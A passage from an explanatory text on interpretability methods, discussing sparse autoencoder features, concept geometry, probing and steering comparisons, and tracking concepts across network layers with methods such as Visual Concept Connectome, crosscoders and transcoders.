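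This may explain why sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds often find different features. One autoencoder might divide the circle of days into seven parts and another into four, and both could reproduce the activations well. The features would differ even though the network represented the days the same way.

To recover a whole concept, one has to find the features that belong together. Comparing the features' directions didn't work, because features for different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success modelling which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. This recovered temperature, colours and political bias, along with a group of features that nobody had been looking for, which tracked the degree of uncertainty in scientific text. They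 still consider the approach unreliable, because features that respond to several things blur the pattern.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of sparse autoencoder works best for concepts with a particular geometry. In the ReLU and JumpReLU types, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so they suit concepts that a linear probe could separate. The TopK type keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each input, so it suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions. If the number is four, an input gets four features whether its concept needs one direction or ten. The paper also introduces SpaDE, a type designed to handle both curved boundaries and concepts that need different numbers of dimensions. SpaDE found concepts that the other types missed, so a concept's absence from one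 sparse autoencoder's features is weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent it.

### Are sparse autoencoder features the natural units?

If sparse autoencoder features were the units in which a network represents concepts, those features should make the concepts easier to detect and control. The evidence so far is mostly discouraging. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features did no better than those trained on the original activations of Gemma-2-9B.

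Peng and colleagues point out that the features come from an imperfect reconstruction, so they contain less information than the activations. This could explain why they don't outperform the activations when there are plenty of examples. But if a single feature matched the concept, a classifier should need very few examples to find it. The features had no advantage when data were scarce either, which is harder to explain if they are the natural units.

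In the second comparison, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them better than sparse autoencoders did. One was a linear probe, and another was to ask a language model whether the text contained the concept. Prompting and further training also worked better than sparse autoencoders for making a model write about a chosen concept.

Features that are easy to describe aren't necessarily good for changing a model's behaviour. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models. They scored each one on how well its features could be described and on how well adding those features steered the model's answers. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, so in a random pair of autoencoders, the one with the more interpretable features was also better for steering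 about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers selected the features most effective for steering, the correlation dropped to about 0. The occupational role vectors showed a similar mismatch, since the part shared by all roles was often the largest but had little effect on the answers.

Peng and colleagues still think sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. For example, researchers can search the features for ones that predict how many people click on a headline. The features don't have to be the network's natural units for this to work, as long as researchers test the resulting ideas on new data.

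### Why "in layer 4" can mislead

In many networks, a concept appears early, passes through several layers, and becomes part of other concepts along the way. Saying that such a concept is "in layer 4" wrongly suggests that it has a single location.

This is especially likely in transformers, where each layer adds its result to a running vector. Suppose the vector after layer 2 is (3, 0) for women and (−3, 0) for men. Layer 3 then adds (0, 10) for long biographies and (0, −10) for short ones. A probe can read gender perfectly from both layers, although layer 3 did not compute it. A map with two cells would divide the painters by gender in layer 2 and by length in layer 3. Someone looking only at the maps might conclude that the network had discarded gender after layer 2.

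We can test whether later layers preserve the same direction by applying the layer 2 probe to them without retraining it. If that probe fails but a newly trained one works, the concept is still there in a different form. This test makes sense only where the layers share the same running vector.

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, follow concepts through image networks without using concept labels:

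1. Divide images of one class into regions, using the network's own activations at each layer.
2. Group similar regions with k-means. Each cluster counts as a concept at that layer.
3. Link concepts in different layers. The strength of a link is the share of the later concept's regions for which a small step towards the earlier concept brings the later layer's activations closer to the later concept.

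In the image network VGG16, one layer had concepts for wheels and for asphalt. Both contributed to a concept in the next layer that the researchers describe as a wheel on the road, which in turn contributed to the class "tow truck". Wheels are therefore represented in both layers, since the later concept depends on the earlier one.

Across three networks, the number of concepts per class peaked at about 20 after 30 to 40% of the layers, then fell to about two in the last layer, typically one for the object and one for the background. Those numbers depend partly on the clustering, which starts with many clusters and removes the noisy ones. The links are also limited because, like TCAV scores, they measure how often a small step helps but not how much. Still, suppressing the discovered concepts reduced the networks' accuracy faster than suppressing random directions did, so the clusters weren't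 arbitrary.

Following concepts across layers can also help explain mistakes. When a ResNet50 network classified a tricycle as a rickshaw, Kowal and colleagues found that the wheels and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, while the collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second of the four layers they examined. Looking only at the last layer would not have shown where the error started.

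*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoder features across all 26 layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 features in each layer. Features for food and electronic devices were mixed in early layers and more clearly separated in later ones. Some relationships lasted through the layers. For example, a search for "fox" consistently found features about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour.

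These observations come from looking at pictures, and the researchers chose the features by their automatically generated descriptions. Each layer had its own sparse autoencoder, so a food feature in layer 3 and another in layer 20 might have little in common besides similar descriptions.

Newer methods connect the layers directly. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues described in 2024, learn one set of features for several layers. A feature might have a strength of 0.1 in layer 2, 0.9 in layer 3 and 0.6 in layer 4, which shows how it changes across layers better than a single layer number would. Transcoders use the activations of one layer to predict the output of a later one, so their features describe part of the computation between the two. Both methods still learn sparse directions, so they may also split a circular representation of the days of the week into many features.

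Self-organizing maps allow a simpler comparison, because the same painters pass through every layer. Suppose 60 painters share a cell on the map of layer 2, but on the map of layer 3 the 30 women are in one cell and the 30 men are in a distant one. If layer 3 receives all its information about the painters from layer 2, layer 2 already contained their gender, and layer 3 only made the difference large enough for the map to show it.
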